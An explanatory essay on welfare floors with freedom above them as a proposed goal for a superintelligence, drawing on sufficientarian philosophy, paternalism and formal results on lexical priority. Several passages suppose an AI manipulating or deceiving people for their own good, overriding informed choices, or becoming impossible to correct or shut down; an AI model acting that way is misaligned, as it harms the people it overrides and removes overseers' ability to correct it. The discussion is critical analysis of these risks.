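# Welfare floors with freedom above them as a goal for superintelligent AI

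## What a floor with freedom above it means

A welfare floor with freedom above it is a proposed goal for a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. An AI with this goal would act to keep every person above some minimum, for instance by preventing extreme suffering or destitution, and would otherwise leave people to run their own lives. The proposal concerns the system's *alignment target*, which is what its designers want it to aim at and for whom. How they get it to aim there is a separate question.

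Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the designers of a superintelligence would have to specify its original motivations. Whether they could keep control of it is a separate problem. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that act against human intentions end up dominating the planet, from gaining access to the benefits of superintelligence. On his definition, people can have that access and never use it, or use it badly, and a welfare floor is a proposal for how to use it.

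Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must stay in control as superintelligence approaches. AI companies were then quarrelling over whether people should eventually pass some decisions to superintelligent systems, as Castro (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, denied wanting people to surrender their free will and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a single task from beginning to end. An AI that maintains a welfare floor governs in this sense, if only for a narrow purpose, because holding everyone above a minimum is something people now expect of states.

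Some opponents of building superintelligence think this debate is premature. *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls the choice of target moot because nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI, and warns that arguing over it makes superintelligence look like a prize worth racing for. These objections concern what to work on first and leave open which target would be best if someone learned how to install one. On that question, the same page suggests that an AI need not solve every problem in human life, only enough to avoid a catastrophically bad result.

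### The two simple targets and the hybrid

Denis, an invented example, is fifty-four and drives a delivery van. He has stopped treating his diabetes, and he will probably lose his left foot to an ulcer within a year. He bets most of his wages and owes three months' rent. A doctor has explained the ulcer to him, and he can explain it back to her correctly, but he says he would rather carry on than live by a clinic's timetable. In this example, a superintelligence could heal the foot in an afternoon, clear his debts and arrange his days so that he never placed another bet, with or without his noticing.

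What the AI should do depends on how its designers rank welfare and autonomy. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person, and *autonomy* is running one's own life by one's own decisions. The simplest welfare target is to promote welfare as far as possible, and an AI with that target heals the foot and stops the betting whatever Denis says. The simplest autonomy target is always to defer to the person's choice, and an AI with that target tells Denis what it knows, offers its help and then leaves him alone. Deference differs a little from obedience, because an obedient AI would treat Denis by force if its operator told it to, whereas a deferential one leaves each person in charge of their own life. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* divides opinion on alignment targets into a camp that wants an AI to follow human instructions and a camp that wants it to hold ethical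 values of its own.

People reject welfare promotion because it would turn adults into wards. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) describes a hypothetical well-aligned superintelligence that secures human happiness by "confining, manipulating, and deceiving us, all for our own good". People also doubt that welfare promotion would improve welfare, since deciding for oneself may be part of what makes a life go well.

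People reject unlimited deference because an AI seems to share the blame if it lets Denis lose his foot when it could easily have saved it. They also doubt that every choice deserves the same respect, since some may result from addiction, despair or a false belief.

A *hybrid target* guarantees a *floor*, a minimum that the AI acts to keep anyone from falling below, and defers to individual choice above it. If the floor rules out losing a limb to a curable disease, the AI treats Denis's foot and lets him go on betting. If it rules out only agony and starvation, the AI leaves the ulcer alone for now, and he may well lose the foot. Both are hybrid targets, but for Denis the one with the lower floor is closer to plain deference than to the other.

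The idea turns up in informal writing under other names. *What kind of AI god should we create?*, an essay that also promotes its author's novel, describes four roles for a superintelligence. The Optimizer handles all significant decisions, the Guide advises but never compels, and the Parent is a hybrid that steps in only to prevent catastrophic choices. The Caretaker is harder to classify. It divides life by subject, leaving people most of their choices but securing the best outcome on critical matters, whereas a floor would only keep people from falling too low.

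The word "floor" can also mean a minimum standard for an AI's conduct. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper on whose values AI should follow, propose a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room above it for differing values. This floor guarantees nothing about how anyone's life goes, so an AI could meet it in full and Denis could still lose his foot.

### Lexical priority

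Calling the floor a guarantee suggests that nothing else may outweigh it. Philosophers call the strict form of this *lexical priority*, in which any gain on the first aim, however small, outweighs every gain on the second. The name comes from dictionary order, in which words beginning with "a" come before words beginning with "b", whatever letters follow.

An AI that gives the floor lexical priority prefers whichever outcome has the smaller total shortfall below the floor, however much autonomy people have in each. It compares autonomy only when the shortfalls are equal. For example, it would put a billion people under curfew rather than leave a single person slightly below the floor.

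The best-known use of strict priority is in John Rawls's theory of justice, which puts basic liberty first. According to *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States* (1992), Rawls holds that society may not sacrifice basic liberty for wealth or any other objective. His second principle then rules out even a minute loss to the least prosperous in exchange for any gain, however large, to those better off. A hybrid target with a lexical floor instead puts a welfare minimum first and liberty second, so Rawls's reasons for strict priority don't automatically carry over.

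His definition also creates a practical difficulty. In the passage Whitfield quotes in *The Priority of Liberty*, a later principle has no force until the earlier ones are "either fully met or do not apply". Among billions of people, someone will always be at some risk of falling below the floor. If the AI counts that risk as a shortfall, it may never get to promoting autonomy, and the hybrid target would then only protect the floor. A designer can avoid this by giving the floor a very large but finite weight, but must then accept that enough freedom for enough people could justify letting someone fall below it.

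### Soft and hard paternalism

Healing Denis's foot raises no difficulty if he agrees to it, but healing it while he sleeps, without his agreement, is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyzes paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will do them good.

*Soft paternalism* permits interfering with a person's choice only when that choice is not sufficiently informed, competent or voluntary. *Hard paternalism* permits overriding even an informed, competent and voluntary choice for the person's own good. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist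 thinks it right, at least sometimes, to stop him even if he knows about the damage and still wants to cross.

Denis knows about his bridge, so unless the betting or his mood has undermined his judgement, soft paternalism gives the AI no ground to treat him. A floor that holds against his refusal is then hard paternalism, however narrow it is. Many people who like the hybrid target probably picture it helping someone confused or desperate, but they disagree about whether it should override an informed refusal.

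A second distinction, between weak and strong paternalism, is easily confused with the first. A weak paternalist will correct the means people choose but not their ends. If Denis wants above all to keep his flat, and his betting is about to lose it for him, a weak paternalist may step in. If he values the betting more than the flat, only a strong paternalist may. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks a related question: whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by a standard outside it. A superintelligence might be very good at finding mistakes of the internal kind, which would make it a better helper but also give it a ready justification for overruling almost anyone.

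The case for interference, as Arneson (1998) summarizes it in *Paternalism*, is that nothing counts against stopping people from harming themselves when one is able to. Liberal opponents reply that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. Contractualists, who justify rules by what people would agree to, take a middle position. They argue that people who know they are prone to depression might all accept a short intervention to prevent suicide, to find out whether they are ill and, if so, try to treat them. This argument supports a floor for emergencies, but gives much less support to a floor that overrides Denis's choices year after year.

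Superintelligence changes the strength of these replies. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope discusses several standard objections to hard paternalism, including the slippery slope, the claim that each person is the best judge of his own interests, and the value of choosing for a person's development. An AI that could predict the course of Denis's illness, and perhaps his regrets, better than he can would considerably weaken the best-judge objection. It wouldn't affect the developmental objection, since people don't learn to run their lives by having something else run them, even if it does so well. It might strengthen the slippery-slope objection, because an AI with so much power could extend its protection without much resistance.

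### The design questions

An instruction to "guarantee a floor" settles very little about Denis's case. The designer must still decide what the floor measures, how high it is, whether it is fixed or relative, whether people may waive it, what triggers intervention, how the AI enforces it, and who may revise it.

A floor could be measured in welfare itself, in resources such as income and housing, or in what people are able to do and be, which philosophers call capabilities. Denis earns a wage, so he may already be above an income floor, and most of any extra income would go to his bookmaker. He is also above a capability floor for now, because treatment is open to him, but he will fall below it once he can no longer walk. What a welfare floor requires depends on what one takes welfare to be. If welfare is only a matter of how people feel, the AI could meet the floor with a drug or a pleasant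 illusion. If it includes making one's own decisions, then overriding Denis lowers his welfare, and the AI has to weigh that loss against the harm to his foot.

The height of the floor determines whether the goal is closer to deference or to welfare promotion. With the floor at the bottom, the AI never acts and the goal is plain deference, but as the floor nears the top, the goal becomes practically the same as welfare promotion. In between, a *negative floor* rules out certain bad conditions, such as extreme suffering, and a *positive floor* guarantees certain goods, such as food, housing, health care or education. Any choice of height also raises the question of whether having enough is what matters morally, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and his critics have long disputed.

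An *absolute floor* is a fixed standard of living, while a *relative floor* rises and falls with what others in the society have. The choice would matter a great deal if superintelligence made most people rich. As others got richer, Denis could fall below a relative floor without his own life getting worse, and the AI would gain a reason to intervene in it.

A *waiver* is a person's valid decision to give up the floor's protection in some matter. Denis might waive it for his foot and keep it for his rent, or sign away all of it at a low moment and want it back in the spring. If anyone can waive everything at any time, the floor amounts to a standing offer of help. A floor that nobody can waive is hard paternalism toward everyone who would have refused it. A high floor that people can easily waive may intrude on them less than a low one they can't.

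A welfare floor needs a rule for when the AI should step in. The AI might wait until Denis has fallen below the floor, which could mean waiting for the amputation. Or it might act on a forecast, and a good enough forecast could have identified him at thirty, before he had placed a bet. Somebody then has to choose how probable the harm must be before the AI acts, and how far in advance it may do so. A different kind of rule would depend on whether he can make the decision in front of him, regardless of how badly his life is going.

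A welfare floor can be enforced by methods ranging from information, offers and restrictions to physical force. One of the gentler methods is the nudge, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced as a way to steer people without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives, for example by putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Nudges are gentle partly because they often fail. A superintelligence that could predict exactly which arrangement of Denis's day would get him to the clinic could decide the outcome without forbidding him anything. Lying is another easy method. Kazeev and Phan observe that an AI that aims only at good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own benefit, so they treat honesty as a constraint that no benefit can override. A designer could add the same constraint to a welfare floor, but would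 have to accept that some people will fall below the floor when a lie would have prevented it.

The last question is who can revise the floor. If nobody can, the first generation's mistakes become permanent. If the AI can, it may raise the floor step by step until little freedom remains above it. In the discussion under *Potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI*, one contributor prefers an AI that sets up an arrangement in which humans make the decisions, rather than the AI making them directly. Even that arrangement may not satisfy everyone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow draws on the republican tradition, which holds that freedom requires a kind of equality, and argues that depending on what superiors allow is a form of slavery, however kind they are. On his view, people above the floor would be free only because the AI went on allowing it, and he concludes that researchers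 have strong reason to stop work that might lead to superintelligence. The objection loses some force if people can correct the AI or shut it down, but it applies in full if the floor works only because nobody can.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can test a hybrid target on a superintelligence, so most of the evidence comes from other settings and applies only by analogy. In experiments, people have chosen rules for sharing out income. Governments have drawn poverty lines, then revised them or declined to. Courts and legislatures have worked out when a patient may refuse life-saving treatment, and AI companies now write policies for how chatbots should respond to a user in crisis. Philosophical and formal arguments don't need this data, but they rest on assumptions about what a superintelligence could know and do.

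The analogies are weakest on cost and knowledge. A government pays for its minimum out of taxes, and a doctor has to guess what her patient really wants. A superintelligence might have far more wealth and guess far better, which would remove some of the usual reasons for keeping a floor low. But governments and doctors can do only so much to a person who won't cooperate. That limit protects people like Denis today, and a superintelligence might not face it.

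## The sufficiency view in political philosophy

Philosophers have argued about something close to a welfare floor since 1987, when Harry Frankfurt published "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Frankfurt rejected the view that economic equality is valuable in itself. He argued that poverty is bad because poor people have too little, however much others have. If everyone had enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others" (quoted in Timmer 2021, *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*). Philosophers now use the term *sufficientarianism* for the view that justice is chiefly a matter of everyone having enough.

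For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than he has. He may still be unhappy, lonely or ill, so long as he can't reasonably blame his troubles on a shortage of money. *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* points out that this standard can differ from one person to the next because people have different aims and circumstances.

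Frankfurt also observed, in a passage quoted in Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, that moving people nearer to having enough may do them no good. Suppose a hospital has thirty doses of a drug and ten patients who each need five. If it shares the doses equally, each patient gets three and nobody is cured, but it could cure six patients by giving them full courses and the others nothing.

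These arguments were more an attack on equality than a plan for replacing it. Benbaji judged Frankfurt's positive case for sufficiency incomplete and tried to complete it in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005). In *On Inequality* (2015), Frankfurt softened "no moral consequence" to "no special or deliberate concern". According to a review of the book, he also insisted that his arguments have no political implications.

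### The positive and negative theses

Most discussion of the view now uses terms from Paula Casal's article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). The *positive thesis* is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. Sufficientarians usually take this to mean that helping people below the threshold has priority over helping anyone above it. The *negative thesis* is that once people have enough, no further principles of distribution apply. Many people accept only the positive thesis. Timmer lists egalitarians, libertarians and republicans whose theories include a threshold.

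In a hybrid target, the floor seems to match the positive thesis of the sufficiency view and the freedom above it the negative thesis, though the floor is the closer match.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, tries to derive both theses from compassion. He imagines an impartial spectator whose compassion for someone badly off is a reason to help. If that person's life keeps improving, his requests for more eventually stop moving the spectator, and Crisp puts the threshold at that point. Compassion supports the claims of people below the threshold, which gives him the positive thesis, but not the claims of anyone above it, which gives him the negative thesis.

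Crisp's best-known example is set in Beverly Hills, where someone has a spare bottle of expensive wine to give to either Rich or Super Rich. A *prioritarian*, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, has to prefer giving it to Rich. Crisp thinks it makes no moral difference who gets the bottle. Temkin noted in his reply, *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), that the example also threatens egalitarians, since giving the wine to Rich would narrow the gap between the two.

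The example is persuasive, but it shows only that compassion stops at some level of welfare, and people in Beverly Hills are very well off. Where it stops seems to depend on how soft-hearted the spectator is. Crisp replied to Temkin that he meant a "theorized" compassion that tracks just claims, which makes the spectator a device for working out what justice requires. This protects him from objections about how people actually feel. But as Segall points out, if the spectator responds only to just claims, those claims set the threshold and compassion adds nothing.

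### Casal's hospital and the versions that followed

Casal's counterexample to the negative thesis is a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It receives a donation that includes spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and its administrators arbitrarily reserve all of it for a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair. Anyone who holds the negative thesis has to disagree, because every patient already had enough before the donation.

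The hospital example is a better test than the Beverly Hills one because its patients are not rich and none has a special claim to the gift. But it doesn't count against the positive thesis, since few people who want fair shares of the films would cut medicine to provide them. Casal didn't reject thresholds either. Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal concluded sufficiency principles can supplement equality and priority for the worse off but can't replace them.

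Some sufficientarians accept the verdict that Casal finds unfair. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen argue that indifference to inequality is plausible once people have enough to be free from duress, and Philipp Kanschik adds that such indifference is compatible with progressive taxation. Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a *shift thesis*, which holds that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. Further benefits may begin to count for less, or the reasons may change in kind, so that equality, for example, starts to matter where urgent need did before. A follower of Shields can therefore condemn the hospital's administrators. *Why not More Equality?* reads Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent, and suggests that an agnostic might still have practical reasons to deal with insufficiency first.

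Robert Huseby stays closer to the original view. He defends strict priority for people below the threshold because it stops gains at the top from outweighing the needs of the worst off, though Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, thinks this is too strict. Huseby also sets more than one threshold, so a person's priority falls in steps as their life improves.

Timmer thinks the negative thesis was never essential. On his definition, sufficientarians make three claims about some good, such as income:

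- The *priority claim* is that benefits in some ranges matter more than benefits in others, and not merely as a means to equality or some other goal.
- The *continuum claim* is that at least two of these ranges lie on a single scale, as incomes above and below a poverty line do.
- The *deficiency claim* is that the lower a range lies, the more priority it has.

None of these claims determines what should happen within a range. Above the threshold, a sufficientarian in Timmer's sense can support sharing goods equally, favouring the worse off, maximizing total welfare or applying no principle at all.

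Timmer's definition of sufficientarianism includes a priority claim and a continuum claim. He notes that Rawls makes only the priority claim, because liberty and wealth are different goods on different scales. An AI with a hybrid target puts welfare below the floor ahead of welfare above it, which is a sufficientarian ranking, and also ahead of autonomy, which is a different good. Frankfurt's and Crisp's arguments support only the ranking within welfare. They give no reason to put welfare below the floor ahead of autonomy, or autonomy ahead of welfare above the floor.

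### Why one level should be special

All these versions need a reason to treat one level of welfare differently from the levels around it, and Segall argues that nobody has found one. His argument covers only claims about which outcomes are better, not claims about what people owe one another, and he considers two rules. On the strong rule, a benefit that lifts someone over the threshold matters more than an equally large benefit that doesn't. On the weak rule, any benefit below the threshold, however small, outweighs any benefit above it, however large, and among people below the threshold, the worse off come first. The weak rule closely resembles a floor with lexical priority.

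Segall asks for whom the outcome that sufficientarians favour is better. The recipient needn't benefit more than someone else would have. A spoonful of caviar might satisfy a hungry homeless man and a wealthy connoisseur equally, and sufficientarians would still prefer to give it to the homeless man. The outcome needn't make a giver more virtuous, since sufficientarians also welcome a man's escape from poverty when he strikes gold without anyone's help. It needn't be better for society as a whole either. If the threshold is 20 and two people could have welfare levels of either 19 and 25 or 21 and 22, sufficientarians choose 21 and 22, although that outcome contains less total welfare.

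The rules can even favour a prospect that is worse for the only person affected. In one of Segall's cases, Bob has an equal chance of being at 19 or at 21, and he must choose between two treatments before finding out which. The first works only if he is at 19 and would raise him to 21, while the second works only if he is at 21 and would raise him to 30. The first guarantees him 21, and the second gives him an even chance of 19 or 30. Some very cautious people would take the guarantee, but the gamble has the higher expected welfare, 24.5 against 21. If Bob is in a coma, someone who follows the weak rule has to choose the guarantee for him. An AI with a lexical floor would be in the same position whenever anyone took a risk that might leave them slightly below it, such as starting a business or going to sea in a small boat.

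Segall concedes that favouring outcomes that are better for nobody doesn't by itself count against the sufficiency view, because egalitarians and prioritarians sometimes favour such outcomes too. But egalitarians can justify this by saying that equality has a value of its own, and prioritarians can say the same of benefits to the badly off. Segall finds no similar value that would justify the threshold. Extra concern for the badly off supports prioritarianism, on which the concern fades gradually and no level is special. Autonomy seems more promising, since destitute people have so little of it, but he can't see why it would matter apart from its effect on wellbeing. An appeal to fairness would still leave unexplained why fairness demands less above the threshold.

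The best reply is that a threshold doesn't have to mark a fact about welfare. Timmer distinguishes *natural* thresholds, such as the point at which someone is content or eats enough calories, from *political* ones, which rest on what people owe one another. A society might choose a political threshold by a fair democratic procedure. If a critic asks why the line isn't slightly lower, the procedure settles the question for now, provided people can challenge the result. Timmer adds that the line needn't be wholly arbitrary. A person can be completely free from deprivation, so being "extremely" free from it makes no relevant difference. A difference can also be real without an exact boundary, as with day and night.

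This reply succeeds partly because Segall's argument never applied to duties. The reply works for a government, which can present the minimum as something citizens owe each other. It works less well for an AI whose goal is a ranking of outcomes, because Segall criticizes such rankings. The AI's designers could instead treat the floor as an agreement among people that the AI carries out. But then people would have to actually agree, and Timmer's proviso would also apply to the AI, so it would have to let people challenge and change the floor.

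### Three accounts of "enough"

Frankfurt, Martha Nussbaum and Elizabeth Anderson each define "enough" differently, and they would probably disagree about Denis. Frankfurt's standard concerns money. Denis can't reasonably blame his wages for his ulcer, or for the rent he owes if he bets the money. He may therefore have enough already by this standard, which doesn't cover most of what is going wrong in his life. If an AI extended the standard from money to life in general, it would have to decide whether Denis's contentment must be reasonable to count. If not, he would meet the standard by saying he would rather carry on. Otherwise, somebody else would have to judge whether his contentment is reasonable.

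Nussbaum's standard covers much more. She holds that a decent political order must secure a threshold level of ten central capabilities for every citizen, including life, bodily health, emotions and play. Falling short on any of them is a failure of basic justice however well the person does on the rest, so a high income can't make up for bad health. The standard leaves room for refusal, and Denis still meets it for now. But the capabilities can conflict. Forcing treatment on him would protect his health but reduce his power to run his own life, and Nussbaum treats the capabilities as incommensurable. Timmer concludes that her view gives anyone below a threshold priority over people above it but offers no guidance on choosing between different shortfalls. Nussbaum has suggested that a cost-benefit analysis might be necessary in such conflicts, even though it would leave out some of what matters.

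For Anderson, whether people have enough depends on how they relate to one another. They have enough when they can live as equal citizens of a democracy, without being oppressed or at another person's mercy. How much a person needs may depend partly on what others have, since she needs more schooling to hold her own among highly educated people. Denis could lose a foot and remain an equal citizen if his society provided for him properly. An AI guided by Anderson might therefore give less weight to his ulcer than to his landlord's power over him.

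### Moving the view to a superintelligence

These philosophers were mostly thinking about institutions that distribute scarce goods. A superintelligence might have far more to distribute, and it could also affect things that a tax office can't, such as whom people befriend and what they believe.

The argument from the thirty doses mostly disappears without scarcity, because an AI that can make fifty doses doesn't have to choose whom to save. The worry in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, that ever harder cases would use up all the money available for anything else, shrinks for the same reason. Casal's objection becomes more important, because if the AI could bring everyone up to the floor in its first year, most of the remaining decisions would be about the surplus, and the negative thesis doesn't help with any of them. Some goods would stay scarce however much the AI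 produced. Part of the value of an education, for example, comes from having a better one than other applicants, and Timmer suggests that a sufficientarian could apply a principle of equality to that part.

Crisp's positive argument carries over best to a world with superintelligent AI because it rests on compassion, and suffering is no less a reason to help when resources are abundant. But compassion extends beyond material need, and it has one less limit when help becomes easier to give. The impartial spectator would feel compassion for a wealthy widow in grief, though a government can do very little for her. A superintelligence might be able to find her good company or change how she remembers her husband. If the floor is set at the point where compassion ends, it could extend into parts of life where many people would want no help at all.

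Of these standards, contentment fares worst when applied to a superintelligence, which might make people content by changing what they want, whereas a government has to change their circumstances. Frankfurt's alternative wording, which requires contentment to be reasonable, rules out the crudest ways of doing this, but it doesn't rule out an AI that patiently argues everyone into modest but reasonable ambitions. Anderson's standard may instead be too demanding for the AI to satisfy. If people fall below the threshold whenever they are at the mercy of someone stronger, a superintelligence that nobody can correct may put everyone below it, which is close to Sparrow's objection.

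Timmer suggests that when it is unclear whether someone has enough, sufficientarians could act as if the person doesn't. This suggestion would also need reversing for an AI that intervenes by force. Giving a cash benefit to someone who already has enough wastes a little money, but forcing help on them takes away their freedom, so in doubtful cases the AI should probably assume that the person is above the floor.

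The largest gap is that the sufficiency view doesn't protect freedom above the floor. Its negative thesis is about what people can claim, and it has no bearing on what others may do to them. If Rich has no claim to the wine, nobody wrongs him by keeping it from him, but it doesn't follow that anyone may pour it down his throat. In a passage that Segall quotes, Benbaji's version of the view lets the "purely utilitarian solution" prevail among people on the same side of the line. Benbaji is discussing how to divide benefits between people, not whether to interfere in one person's life. But an AI that took his principle as its whole target would maximize welfare above the floor, and it would stop Denis's betting as readily as an AI with no floor at all.

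This gap is seldom visible in how governments act, because a state that owes a citizen nothing more usually does nothing more, if only to save money. A superintelligence would have no such reason to hold back. Its designers would need a separate argument for freedom above the floor, based on the value of running one's own life or on a right against interference.

Segall says a sufficientarian can also care about autonomy, so that sufficiency favours Bob's guaranteed 21 while respect for Bob favours letting him gamble. He sees nothing wrong with holding both values, but an AI that held both would need some way to decide between them. If autonomy matters enough to protect Denis's choices just above the floor, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing just below it.

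## The objection that a threshold makes small differences decisive

A sharp welfare floor is open to objection even before anyone weighs welfare against autonomy. Suppose an AI could measure each person's welfare as a number, with the floor at 10. Someone at 9 and someone at 10 lead almost the same life. But if the floor has lexical priority, raising one person from 9 to 10 matters more than any improvement above 10, however large and however many people share it. Critics doubt that any difference between the two lives could justify such a sudden drop in the importance of further gains.

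### Three rules for ranking outcomes

How serious this objection is depends on how the AI counts shortfalls. Let *w* stand for a person's welfare and *F* for the floor. An AI could pursue the floor by any of these rules:

- The *headcount rule* is to make the number of people with *w* ≥ *F* as large as possible.
- The *shortfall rule* is to make the sum of everyone's shortfalls as small as possible. A person's shortfall is *F* − *w* if she is below the floor and 0 if she isn't.
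- The *weighted rule* is to make the sum of everyone's *v*(*w*) as large as possible, where *v*(*w*) is *w* − *F* for a person above the floor and −*K* × (*F* − *w*) for a person below it. The weight *K* is a finite number greater than 1, so one point gained below the floor counts as much as *K* points gained above it.

The headcount and shortfall rules give no weight to welfare above the floor. A designer can add it as a tie-breaker, which gives the floor lexical priority over it.

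Suppose the AI can do only one of two things. Act X lifts one person from 9 to 10. Act Y lifts 1,000 people from 11 to 60, or from barely adequate lives to very good ones. X removes one point of shortfall and Y removes none, so an AI with a lexical floor does X. It would do the same if Y gave the 1,000 people more autonomy instead of more welfare. Under the weighted rule, X is worth *K* and Y is worth 1,000 × 49 = 49,000, so the AI does Y unless *K* exceeds 49,000.

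The headcount rule has its own defect, because it can favor a small gain over much larger ones. If the AI can lift either one person from 9 to 10 or ten people from 1 to 8, only the first act adds to the number who have enough. An AI that follows the rule therefore leaves the ten at 1, although helping them would remove 70 points of shortfall instead of one. The rule also gives the AI no reason to stop someone at 9 from sinking to 1. Counting heads seems sensible in Frankfurt's hospital example because three-fifths of a course of the drug cures nobody, but a life at 8 is much better than a life at 1.

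### What the axiomatic work proves

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, prove that a ranking of outcomes follows the headcount rule exactly when it meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete and consistent. It must not depend on which person is in which position. Anyone whose situation is the same in two outcomes must not affect how those outcomes compare. The last condition, *sufficientarian judgment*, is that if everyone starts out alike and a change to Alice's situation makes society worse, no change to anyone else's situation can then make up any part of the loss.

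The central step of the proof begins by supposing that there are three grades of life: good, middling and bad. Everyone starts at middling, and then Alice drops to bad. By sufficientarian judgment, moving Bob from middling to good is now no improvement. But a good life ranks above a middling one, and Alice's situation is the same whether or not Bob moves, so by the third condition his move must be an improvement. This contradiction means there can be at most two grades, enough and not enough. The four conditions together produce a rule that puts helping someone at 9 ahead of helping ten people at 1, even though the fourth condition sounds like a firm commitment to the worst off.

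Chambers and Ye also weaken the condition, so that a gain to Bob may do some good but can never make society as well off as it was at the start. With two people, this leads to *leximin*, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is and uses the next worst off only to break ties.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, start from lexical priority, which they call absolute priority. They reject the headcount rule for two reasons. It violates the strong Pareto principle, on which helping someone at nobody's expense is always an improvement, because raising a person from 1 to 8 leaves the headcount unchanged. It also conflicts with the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people, because moving one point from a person at 10 to a person at 1 would lower the headcount.

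Under the rule they defend, the AI or other decision-maker first adds up each act's shortfalls below the threshold, giving extra weight to the largest, and compares welfare at and above the threshold only if the totals are equal. This is close to the shortfall rule with a tie-breaker, so it satisfies Pareto but still selects act X.

Bossert and colleagues also compare populations of different sizes. The *critical level* is the welfare at which adding one more person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. They prove that, given absolute priority and strong Pareto, a constant critical level can't lie below the threshold. *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert 2021) treats the simpler case in which the two levels are equal. On either version, each life below the threshold counts as a loss that no number of lives at 60 can offset. An AI that ranked outcomes this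 way would have a reason to prevent the birth of any child who would live at 9, even if she would be glad to be alive.

*Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) derives the headcount rule in three ways, one of which uses a liberal principle of non-interference. Despite this apparent connection to freedom, the ranking depends only on people's levels of well-being, so it can't distinguish someone who reached a level of 60 by her own choices from someone whom an AI steered there.

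### The excessiveness objection

Knight grants for the sake of argument that some threshold matters morally and objects only to giving it lexical priority. He sets the threshold at 100 and compares an outcome in which one person has 200 and another has 99 with an outcome in which both have 100. Lexical priority favours the second, although one person loses 100 points so that the other can gain one. It would still favour the second if ten people, or ten billion, each lost 100 points for that same gain.

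His other two cases concern fairness. In one, half the people work tirelessly at useful jobs, while the other half, who are equally talented, burn down their own houses. Lexical priority ranks a world where the workers have 100 and the arsonists 200 above a world where the workers have 200 and the arsonists 99. Similarly, an AI that guaranteed Denis's rent would have to pay it again each time he bet it away, whatever this cost other people. Superintelligence might make the cost trivial, and the unfairness would then matter less.

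In the remaining case, the floor is 100 and three people could have either 200, 200 and 99 or 300, 100 and 100. Lexical priority favours the second outcome because it brings the third person up to the floor, even though the second person loses half of what she would have had and the first gains that amount. Sufficientarians often say that equality or priority for the worse off can apply once everyone has enough. Knight observes that this doesn't help here, because not everyone has enough yet. Autonomy doesn't help either if a designer ranks it lexically below the floor.

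Crisp could reply that only benefits above a certain size have absolute priority, and that one point is trivial. Knight, following the philosopher Nils Holtug, answers that the line between trivial and nontrivial benefits has the same defect as the threshold. At some size, an infinitesimal increase would turn a benefit that counts for almost nothing into one that outweighs everything above the threshold. Dividing welfare into separate capabilities, as Nussbaum does, repeats the problem for each capability, because each has its own threshold.

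These cases work only if the reader agrees that 99 and 100 are nearly the same. The objection is weaker if the floor marks a sharp change in how life goes, such as the point where pain becomes so severe that a person can attend to nothing else. But even severe pain comes in degrees, so some gains just below such a floor would still be small.

### Lexical priority under risk

Acts usually change the probability that someone will fall below the floor, so an AI needs a rule for risk. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-step rule to risky choices. The AI adds up the shortfalls in each possible outcome and averages the totals, weighted by probability. It compares gains above the threshold only if two acts have exactly the same expected shortfall.

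Suppose someone has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling from 10 to 9. Removing that risk lowers the expected shortfall by a billionth of a point, while act Y doesn't lower it at all. The AI therefore removes the risk and leaves the thousand people at 11, and would do the same if there were a million of them. Adler and colleagues present this as a distinctive feature of their approach, which treats any insufficiency as important "regardless of its probability".

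They also prove that, if strong Pareto holds for outcomes without risk, absolute priority is incompatible with ranking acts by the expected value of a single measure of social welfare. Absolute priority can also make small changes in circumstances cause sudden changes in policy. If two plans carry the same expected shortfall and only one includes act Y, the AI chooses that one, but it drops the plan as soon as anyone finds an extra billion-to-one risk in it. Adler and colleagues describe a version that avoids both problems by ignoring welfare above the threshold. An AI with this version would have no reason to do act Y even if the act had no downside.

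Risk makes lexical priority much worse for a powerful agent than for a weak one. A health ministry can't detect or remove a one-in-a-billion risk, so it soon runs out of things it can do for the floor and has money and attention left for parks and libraries. A superintelligence could find such risks on every staircase and reduce each one a little further, so its work on the floor would never end. Learning more would give it more reasons to put off everything else.

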